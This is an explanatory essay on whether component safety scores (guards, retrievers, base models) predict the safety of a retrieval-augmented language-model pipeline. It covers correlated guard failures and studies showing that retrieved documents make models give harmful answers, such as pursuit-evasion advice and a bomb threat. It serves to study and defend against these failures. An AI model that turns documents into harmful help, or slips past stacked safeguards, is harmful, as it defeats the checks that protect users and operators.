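# Whether component safety scores predict the safety of an assembled language-model pipeline

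## The parts of a pipeline and what each safety score measures

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one inside a larger application, such as a bank's help assistant or a government chatbot, which usually combines the model with other software. A retriever fetches documents that may be relevant to the user's request. Guard classifiers, which are separate models, label a request or a response safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. A prompt template, a fixed text and layout, combines the instructions, the documents and the user's request into the model's input. The assembled system, with its parts in a fixed order, is called a pipeline.

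Developers commonly test each of these parts for safety on its own, which gives each a component score. The organisation that runs the pipeline needs to know how often someone who asks the whole system for something harmful will get it. An end-to-end test measures this by sending requests through the assembled pipeline and judging what the user would receive. But a pipeline has many interchangeable parts and settings, and each change requires a new test. Component scores are usually already available, so estimating the safety of the whole pipeline from them would avoid this repeated testing. Whether that is possible depends first on what the scores measure.

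### One request on its way through

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to escape a police pursuit. The input guard classifies the request, and if it labels the request "unsafe", the user gets a refusal and nothing else runs. Otherwise the retriever searches its collection and returns, say, an article on how police follow cars with GPS trackers. The template combines the instructions, the article and the question into one text, and the base model (the language model without the other parts) writes a response. The output guard then classifies that response, usually together with the request, and the user receives either the response or a refusal. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which a model turned a harmless document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

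Answering a question with documents that a retriever has fetched goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An and colleagues write it as

r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

where q is the user's query, Dₖ the k documents that the retriever returns for it, i the instruction (for example, to answer only from the documents), G the base model and r its response. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the pieces. Without retrieval the formula is r = G(i′ ⊕ q). The instruction changes along with the documents, so a comparison of a model with and without retrieval is already a comparison of two templates.

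She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, supply the notation for guards: g_in(q) for the input guard and g_out(q, r) for the output guard, each equal to 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". With J for the safety judge, the model or person that labels responses in a test, a harmful request q ends in failure exactly when

g_in(q) = 1, J(q, r) = harmful, and g_out(q, r) = 1.

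The pipeline's unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests for which all of this holds at once.

Real pipelines differ from the outline in ways that affect the scoring. Builders may give the guards the query alone or the query with the retrieved documents, and She et al. test both. Flagged requests are also not always refused. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a model), most interfaces of Claude Fable 5.1 send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safety of the response then depends on Opus 4.8.

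### The usual score of each part

The usual score for a base model is also an unsafe response rate, measured without the rest of the pipeline. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets and used Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta, to label the responses. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions and Mistral-V0.3 to 20.5%. These rates would change with different questions and a different judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer, and counted a response as unsafe when at least two of three guard classifiers flagged it. One of the three, Google's ShieldGemma, computes a probability of harm under each of four policies, so they also had to choose a threshold, which they set at 0.5. The three classifiers often disagreed.

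Developers report a model's unsafe response rate alongside its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it doesn't answer, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect unsafe response rate. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes both rates. Neither rate separates harmful requests the model declines because it will not help from those it declines because it lacks the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser label the two kinds of refusal separately and argue that a refusal for lack of information should not count as true safety. The distinction matters particularly in pipelines, where a retriever can supply the missing information.

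The retriever's score is the share of harmful requests for which it returns harmful passages. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) scored six retrievers this way in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They had a language model write one harmful passage for each of 520 malicious queries, mixed these passages into Wikipedia, and counted how often each retriever ranked the matching passage first. This ranged from 16% of queries for DPR to 61% for LLM2Vec. The share of queries with any harmful passage in the top five, matching or not, ranged from 73% to almost 100%.

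An and colleagues made a similar count on Wikipedia with nothing planted in it, and found an unsafe document in only 5.3% of the sets of five that their retriever returned. They used a different retriever and different questions, and required two judges to agree, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the gap must come from the collection, because a retriever can return only what is there. A low score may also just reflect a poor retriever. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the retrievers that did well on harmless questions generally did well on malicious ones too, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser warn that a retriever that misses the dangerous document will inflate the whole system's safety score.

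Guard classifiers have two scores. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard labels safe (papers often call it the false negative rate, or report its complement, recall). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it labels unsafe. If a guard computes a probability, changing the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so a miss rate is of little use without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, gives both rates for 18 guards on prompts, written reasoning and final responses. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the harmful items and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. The ShieldGemma guards and LlamaGuard-2 had false alarm rates far above their miss rates on all three types of text.

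A template produces no responses, so it has no score of its own. Testers measure its effect by comparing one model's scores with and without it. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without a system prompt.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) extends the method by adding a guard. Its security model passed 93.00% of a safety test with a system prompt, and 98.25% when Llama Guard 3 was added. Failures fell from 7.00% to 1.75%, so roughly a quarter of them got past the guard. That fraction resembles a miss rate, but it applies to the failures this model still produces under this prompt, and a table of guard scores would not have supplied it.

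### A score belongs to a component and a test distribution

Every one of these scores is an average over some collection of inputs. The miss rate of a guard g is properly a function of two things, the guard and the distribution P from which the harmful test items come:

m(g, P) = Pr[g(x) = 1], for x drawn from P.

People tend to drop the P and speak of "the guard's miss rate", as if it were a property like weight.

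A classifier's score on familiar datasets can overstate how well it will do on new ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 samples from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912. Fomin attributes the drop to the classifiers having partly learned to recognise datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of these datasets, such as the layout of an email, also revealed the label. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by about 1 to 25 percentage points,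 so the average drop would be a poor guide to performance on a new dataset.

Some safety scores also depend on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set. In one test set from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a guard of that name, only 6.5% of 945 responses were harmful. Fifteen more false alarms and one more miss lowered precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, from 0.689 to 0.568. The same fifteen false alarms would raise the false alarm rate by less than two percentage points, because that rate is calculated over nearly 900 harmless responses.

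The form of the input can also differ between testing and deployment. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* acknowledges this difference in its tests on responses, which present each response alone, as though a user had typed it. Its tests on requests use the same form that a deployed guard receives.

Assembling a pipeline changes the distribution of inputs to its parts in two ways. First, earlier parts filter what later parts receive. An output guard sees responses only to requests that the input guard has passed and the base model has not refused, and these are likely to be the harder cases. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 also filter in stages within the guard itself. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a separate classifier receives only what the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. Second, earlier parts add material. The retriever and the template surround the query with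 text that was absent from the bare model's test, and An and colleagues found that this raised unsafe responses from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B. A component's score can therefore be accurate for its own test but unsuitable for calculating the pipeline's safety.

### Several suppliers, one application

The parts often come from different organisations, which makes such changes hard to notice. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), give the example of a customer service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, the client's developer adds guards and a knowledge base, and users add their own preferences. Each party can usually see and control only its own part. When one party changes its part, the inputs to the next part change too, and the effects may grow or cancel as they pass through the pipeline. Neumann and Singh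 call this a cascade.

Neumann and Singh illustrate such a cascade with an invented case. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the combined text a mental health crisis, and the model writes a crisis response while the system files a formal report. The database, the classifier and the model may each have done what its supplier intended. Neumann and Singh offer no measurements, so their paper supports the possibility of such cascades but doesn't show how often they occur. They argue that tests of a model alone miss these interactions, and that tests of a finished application may detect a bad outcome without showing which part or combination of parts caused it.

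Some practitioners have nevertheless concluded that safety tests should cover the finished application. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, came to test this way. Existing benchmarks mostly covered base models alone, but the agency was about to release chatbots with system prompts, retrieval and guards, any of which could alter their safety. Goh and colleagues therefore recommend that a development team expose the entire application through a single interface, which testers treat as a black box. The safety score is the share of test prompts that get a safe response. What counts as safe depends on the application. For example, a general safety classifier may pass a refund chatbot's kind and harmless reply to a message about self-harm, even though the chatbot's owner wanted no reply on that subject at all.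 The researchers therefore tell organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", preferably against human labels.

The agency tested two public-facing chatbots this way, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more elaborate ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. Goh and colleagues report that the two chatbots behaved notably differently and that the tests revealed risks before release. They do not compare the results with component scores, so the pilot does not show how wrong a prediction from the parts would have been. They caution that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, because the prompts cover a limited range and the judge makes mistakes. They also note that an application with a poor score might still be released if, for instance, users must log in. An end-to-end score applies only to the test distribution and pipeline configuration used. If the retriever is replaced,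 the testers must repeat the tests or go back to reasoning from the parts.

### Three meanings of "the scores compose"

The claim that component scores "compose" into a pipeline score may mean any of three things, some much stronger than others. The following sections test all three.

In the exact sense, component scores predict a pipeline's safety if a known formula can calculate the pipeline's unsafe response rate from them. A familiar candidate is to multiply the model's failure rate by the guard's miss rate. An organisation needs a formula like this to state a failure rate for a pipeline it has never run.

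A weaker claim is that the component scores set an upper bound on the pipeline's rate, without determining how far below it the rate lies. That is often enough to decide whether to release the pipeline, provided the bound is low enough to be useful. However, the pipeline's rate can exceed the bound if the components were scored on inputs unlike those they receive in the pipeline. For example, a model with a rate of 0.3% when tested on its own may have a higher rate when it is given documents.

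The ranking reading uses component scores only to predict which pipeline is safer. If model A has a lower unsafe response rate than model B when tested alone, then the pipeline with A is safer than the otherwise identical pipeline with B. This is all a buyer needs to choose between models. It does not follow from a bound, because the pipeline with the lower ceiling on its unsafe response rate could still have the higher actual rate. Some evidence supports the ranking reading. The eleven models that An and colleagues tested kept much the same order once they had documents, although Gemma-7B moved from sixth safest to second. Among the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, the two safest without documents were also the two safest with them, but Qwen-2.5-7B, third safest on its own, became the least safe when the documents contained the harmful answer.

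## Calculating a pipeline's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts

An exact formula for a pipeline's unsafe response rate does exist, but the usual component scores are not the numbers that go into it. The chain rule of probability splits the rate into three factors:

P(harm reaches the user) = P(input guard passes the request) × P(unsafe response, given that it passed) × P(output guard misses it, given both).

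Suppose a pipeline receives 10,000 harmful requests. The input guard passes 1,000 of them, the model answers 150 of those unsafely, and the output guard misses 45 of the 150 unsafe responses. The formula gives 10% × 15% × 30% = 0.45%, which equals 45 out of 10,000 because the counts in between cancel. The chain rule therefore holds however the parts affect one another. But its second and third factors are conditional rates, covering only the requests that got that far, so a developer can measure them only by giving each part what the earlier parts let through.

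### The independence estimate

Suppose the developer has only separate scores for the same three parts. The input guard misses 10% of harmful requests, the model answers 5% of the full set unsafely, and the output guard misses 10% of the harmful responses in a benchmark. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05%, or 5 requests in 10,000, which is a ninth of the true rate. This estimate is too low because it uses unconditional rates where the chain rule requires conditional ones. When a request gets past the input guard, the model is three times as likely to answer unsafely as it is on the full set, and the output guard is three times as likely to miss that unsafe answer as it is to miss a harmful response in the benchmark.

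Multiplying the parts' failure rates can also overestimate the pipeline's failure rate, because a request obscure enough to get past the guard may be too obscure for the model to follow.

Multiplying the parts' failure rates gives an independence estimate, which is correct when knowing that one part has failed does not change the chance that the next one fails. This calculation is the usual argument for stacking safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states it in general form: if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability equal to the product of all the mᵢ. An example about safety techniques in general, from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), shows how much the result depends on independence. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together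 once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing.

The failures of real safeguards can be far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models as judges of proposed agent actions. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. Multiplying their miss rates, which assumes independence, gives only 1.1%.

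### What the scores establish without independence

Even if nobody knows how the failures overlap, the component scores limit the probability that they happen together. For two events with probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). With a third event of probability c, the limits for all three are max(0, a + b + c − 2) and min(a, b, c). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1935. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues explain them with areas in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). Two shapes of fixed size inside a square can overlap completely, partly or not at all, so their sizes alone do not determine the overlap.

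The bounds apply to the pipeline only if all three failures are defined on the same requests. Suppose the developer pairs each of the 10,000 requests with a prepared harmful response, and the output guard misses 1,000 of these responses. Suppose also that the guard would give the same verdict on the model's own unsafe response to each request. The failure rates are again 10% for the input guard, 5% for the model and 10% for the output guard. At one extreme, the input guard blocks all 500 requests that the model would answer unsafely, and the pipeline never fails. At the other, both guards fail on all 500, and the pipeline fails on 5% of requests. Both cases are consistent with the scores. The independence estimate of 0.05% is near the bottom of this range, so the true rate can be only slightly lower but up to a hundred times higher. The estimate is similarly close to the bottom of the range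 whenever the failure rates are small.

An organisation could rely on the upper bound if it can tolerate a 5% failure rate, but not if it needs 0.1%. In the second case, the component scores don't justify relying on the product of the parts' failure rates either.

The developer can narrow the range by measuring how often the output guard misses unsafe responses written by this particular model. If it misses 10% of them, then at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of requests can end in harm. That ceiling is ten times lower, and it requires no assumption about the input guard, provided the model's responses stay the same once the pipeline is assembled. The earlier example of the security model with Llama Guard 3 included such a conditional rate, since the guard let through a quarter of that model's own failures.

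False refusals combine differently from misses. Yang notes that a stack misses something only if every layer misses it, but a single layer can raise a false alarm. If two guards each flag 5% of harmless requests, together they flag between 5% and 10%. If their errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. The separate scores therefore determine the pair's false refusal rate to within a factor of two but barely constrain its miss rate. Overlap between the guards' errors raises the miss rate but lowers the false refusal rate, because guards that flag the same harmless requests refuse fewer of them in total.

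### Correlation between two safeguards

With two safeguards, a single further number closes the gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates on the same requests. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on lists of ones and zeros in which a one marks a miss. The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a list of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply the formula to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety measures. They point out that the multiplication argument is the special case ρ = 0.

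Even a small correlation matters, and it matters more for better safeguards:

| ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of the weaker pair, but multiplies that of the stronger pair by eleven.

The coefficient is easy to misread because, for most pairs of miss rates, it cannot take every value from −1 to 1. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, calculate the permitted range by putting the Fréchet bounds into the formula. For events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the range is about −0.33 to 0.76, and entering ρ = −1 would produce a negative probability. The range can be much narrower. If one guard misses 1% of requests and another misses 20%, ρ cannot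 exceed about 0.2. At that maximum, the second guard misses everything the first one misses, although a reader might take a correlation of 0.2 for a weak relationship.

Correlated safeguards can still be worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that adding a second safeguard lowers the miss rate by p₁, the first safeguard's miss rate, times the chance that the second catches what the first missed. If both safeguards have a 10% miss rate and their correlation is ρ = 0.5, adding the second lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, half the reduction that independent safeguards would give.

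A developer who has two particular guards doesn't need to estimate ρ. They can run both on the same requests, record each guard's results and count the requests that both miss. The count gives an intersection estimate that includes the correlation, but it describes guards working in parallel on identical inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that deployed safeguards run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes what the next one receives.

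With three guards, the pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all three miss the same request. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of harmful request, and each guard misses two of them. The first guard misses kinds 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4. Any two guards both miss exactly one kind, a quarter of all requests, so every pair is uncorrelated. But all three miss kind 1, so the joint miss rate is 25%, twice the independence estimate of 12.5%. If the third guard instead misses kinds 2 and 3, every pair is still uncorrelated, but no request gets past all three.

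### Shared difficulty

The failures of two safeguards can be correlated even if their builders have never met and share no code or data. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. They assumed the teams would make unrelated mistakes, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separate development does not guarantee this.

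Their argument carries over to safeguards with little change. Imagine all the guards that developers might build for some task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss request x. A request with a high θ is a difficult one. Now pick two guards independently and at random. On one given request x, both miss with probability θ(x)², since for a fixed request the two failures really are independent. Averaging over all requests gives E[θ²], and the definition of variance turns this into

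P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the independence estimate. The second is the variance of difficulty across requests, which is zero if all requests are equally difficult and positive otherwise. The independence estimate is therefore too low, on average, by that variance.

Suppose that 10% of requests are difficult and get past a guard 82% of the time, while the other 90% get past it 2% of the time. Each guard misses 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10% of requests. Two guards both miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8% of requests, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives 1%. The results differ because a request that the first guard misses has an 82% chance of being difficult, which raises the second guard's chance of missing it from 10% to 68%.

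Each additional guard helps less than the last. In the same example, a third guard lowers the joint miss rate only from 6.8% to 5.5%, and ten guards together still miss 1.4% of requests, compared with Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion.

Low failure rates do not prevent this effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of its inputs and two independently written programs fail together on 0.37%, about a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a voting system would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion, if each version failed twice in 10,000 runs. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but seventeen would be needed with a spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee considered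 reasonable to expect.

The variance also depends on the requests in the test, so the correlation between two guards, like a miss rate, is specific to the test distribution. Two guards will look nearly independent on uniformly easy requests, but strongly correlated if a batch of difficult ones is added.

Building safeguards by different methods may make them less likely to fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate is then E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If guards of type B have the same 82% and 2% miss rates as type A, but a different tenth of the requests is difficult for them, an A and a B together miss 0.36%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubted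 that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that a very different method can still be a poor choice if the programs it produces are much less reliable.

Software experiments have found this positive correlation. In the best-known one, described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Twenty-seven never failed, but the rest included groups of programs that failed on the same inputs, and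 these groups spanned different agents and programming languages. A similar study by Nogueira and colleagues, summarised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), used twelve models and 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. None of these programs was a safety guard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to guards. But the results make it hard to argue that two guards fail independently merely because they come from different suppliers.

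Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns averages over many possible pairs, and they note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs. A developer also cannot normally calculate Var(θ), because doing so would require a large number of independently built guards. The theorem gives a reason to distrust the product of the guards' miss rates, but it does not give a corrected figure for a particular pair. To get that figure, the developer has to count the inputs that both guards miss.

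### Interaction effects

So far the parts have stayed the same and only their failures have overlapped. A developer may also want to know what happens when two parts change. Suppose that a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 1% of harmful requests, that adding retrieval raises this to 2%, and that a new prompt template without retrieval raises it to 3%. With both changes the rate is 12%:

| | Old template | New template |
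|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1% | 3% |
| Retrieval | 2% | 12% |

The two separate effects account for only part of the 12%. The rest is an interaction effect, and its size depends on how one expects the separate effects to combine.

If the effects add, retrieval contributes one percentage point and the template two, so the expected rate is 4%. The measured rate is 12%, so the interaction is 8 points. If the effects multiply, retrieval doubles the rate and the template triples it, so the expected rate is 6%, half the measured rate. Statisticians often use a third scale, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Adding the effects on that scale gives an expected rate of 5.9%, and the measured odds are about 2.2 times the expected odds.

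The choice of scale can determine the direction of an interaction. If the rate with both changes had been 5%, it would have been above the 4% predicted by addition and below the 6% predicted by multiplication. An analyst using the additive scale could report that the two changes make each other worse, while one using the multiplicative scale could report that they partly cancel. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

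Addition suits questions about how many people are affected. In 10,000 harmful requests, an interaction of 8 percentage points means 800 more unsafe responses than the separate effects predict. Addition works badly for filters. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests unsafely, and either of two guards alone cuts this to 0.5%, adding the two reductions predicts a rate of −4% with both. Multiplying predicts 0.05%, which assumes that the guards' misses are independent on the requests that the model answers unsafely. If those misses are correlated, the table would show an interaction on the multiplicative scale. Multiplication can fail at high rates. If the chatbot had started at 30% and each change alone had raised the rate to 60%, multiplying would predict 120% for both. The log-odds scale predicts 84% and can never exceed 100%, which is one reason regression models with interaction terms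 commonly use it.

Whatever the scale, the calculation needs all four cells of the table. Changing one part at a time fills only three of them. In the chatbot example, those three rates were 1%, 2% and 3%, and the fourth could still have been either 4% or 12%.

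## The base model and the documents it is given

The chatbot in the last example was hypothetical, but researchers have measured the effect of retrieval on many real models. They ask each model the same harmful questions with and without documents, then compare the rates of unsafe responses.

### Eleven models with and without documents

An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 20 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each. For each of their 5,592 harmful questions, they retrieved the top five passages with BM25, a standard retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. In the prompt template, they instructed the model to answer only from these passages. In the comparison run, they instructed it to use only its own knowledge.

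Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly less safely with documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

The most obvious possible cause is harmful text in Wikipedia. To check this, An and colleagues classified each retrieved set of five documents as unsafe if at least one document contained a harmful answer to the question, and as safe otherwise. The table gives each model's unsafe response rate in each case. The last column combines the previous two, using a calculation explained below.

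| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
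| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Unsafe documents made every model much worse, and safe documents also raised the rate for nine of the eleven. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do, but they are still useful for working out which scores can be combined.

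### Which score goes into the calculation

Of the document sets that the retriever returned, 94.7% were safe and 5.3% unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, weighting the two rates by these shares gives

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%,

which is the rate that An and colleagues measured for the model and retriever together. The agreement is no surprise, since all the numbers come from one experiment and the formula is an identity of probability theory. What matters is which numbers the formula needs: how often the retriever returns each kind of document, and how the model behaves when it has that kind of document in its input.

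That calculation does not use the bare model's score. Suppose a developer knows that 5.3% of document sets are harmful, has measured the 31.5% rate for those sets, and assumes that with harmless documents the model keeps its bare rate of 0.3%. The developer would then calculate 0.947 × 0.3% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 2.0%. This is roughly a fifth of the true rate, even though the developer has accounted for harmful documents correctly. The bare score is not an upper bound either, because the rate with documents is thirty times higher.

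Adding a fixed correction to the score without documents would not help either. Documents added about nine percentage points to the rates of Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, but seventeen to Mistral-V0.3's and less than one to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A fixed multiplier would also fail, since the rate rose thirtyfold for Llama-3-8B and less than twofold for Mistral-V0.3. By either measure, the effect of retrieval depends on the model, so it has to be measured by testing that model with documents.

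A developer who has the two rates with documents can estimate the rate for a different collection. If half the document sets were unsafe, Llama-3-8B's rate would be 0.5 × 7.9% + 0.5 × 31.5% = 19.7%. This estimate assumes the two rates stay the same when the collection changes, which is doubtful here because most of the unsafe documents that An and colleagues found were about malware. The 31.5% therefore largely measures how the model handles malware questions, and a collection full of harmful medical advice might produce a quite different rate.

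Removing unsafe documents from the collection would prevent only a small share of the unsafe responses. Of those Llama-3-8B gave with documents, 82% followed a safe set of documents. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of removal on search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and may search several times before answering. One agent, built on Qwen-2.5-7B and fine-tuned to answer questions accurately, gave harmful responses to 32.4% of one set of harmful requests. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered this only to 31.7%.

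### How harmless documents lead to harmful responses

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents and noticed two patterns. In some responses, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as it did with the article on police GPS trackers. It also used a document explaining why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, to write a speech promoting denial. In other responses, the model added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly takes place without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources.

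A later experiment in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) supports the second pattern. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages, had models fetch one page before responding, and scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that helped with the harmful act. With a page on the same subject that opposed the act, such as a safety warning, the average was 2.25, still higher than with no page.

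In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote a detailed one after fetching emergency advice for fire wardens. The page covered only evacuation and incident reporting. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, and that the model refused again when they masked subject-specific words. The page's subject seems to have brought out knowledge the model already had. However, pages that oppose an act also differ from helpful ones in length, source and wording, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of opposing the act.

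A single document can be enough to make a model less safe. An and colleagues saw a marked change with one passage and a further rise as they added more. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that most of the decline in Llama-3.2-3B's safety appeared when they gave it one Wikipedia document. Letting it search four times, with ten documents each time, made things only slightly worse. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text makes the model less safe. But they varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, and did not test documents on unrelated subjects. Nawal and colleagues did test unrelated documents and found an average harm score of 1.72, slightly below the score with no page, so the subject of the documents evidently matters.

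### Four conditions for the same question

In An and colleagues' study, the questions that brought back harmful documents were different questions from the ones that brought back harmless documents. Some of the gap between the two rates may therefore come from the questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided this by leaving out the retriever and choosing the documents themselves. They put each of their 346 questions to five open models under four conditions:

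- no documents;
- one Wikipedia article that contains the harmful answer;
- articles on the same topic, usually three, that do not contain the answer;
- randomly chosen articles on harmless subjects, again usually three.

All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B was slightly less safe, though its rate of harmful responses stayed very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one response, it wrote that the documents lacked the details the user wanted, then gave a list of steps anyway.

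Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy, meaning how often a response contained the information that the question asked for. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 15.9% without documents to 82.9% with the answer available, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6.4% to 41.3%. Harm rates were lower because the safety judges passed many accurate responses, including descriptions of historical events and answers that the model presented as educational. A response can also be harmful without being accurate. With on-topic articles, Qwen's harm rate rose clearly, but its accuracy was 17.3%, barely higher than without documents, so much of the additional harm must have been something other than the specific answer.

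The low harm rates with random articles are weak evidence of safety. When Phi-4 had no documents, it refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. Given articles on gardening, it refused because they did not mention the subject. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that models also tend to refuse harmless questions they could otherwise have answered correctly when every retrieved document is irrelevant. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% of a set of harmless questions correctly with relevant documents and 0.3% with random ones. A model that refuses because its documents are irrelevant will look safe on almost any test, but only until the retriever finds something relevant.

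### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

In one study, safe documents raised the unsafe response rate of nine out of eleven models, while in the other, on-topic documents that lacked the answer clearly raised it for one out of five. Both studies used Wikipedia and told the models to rely only on the documents. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

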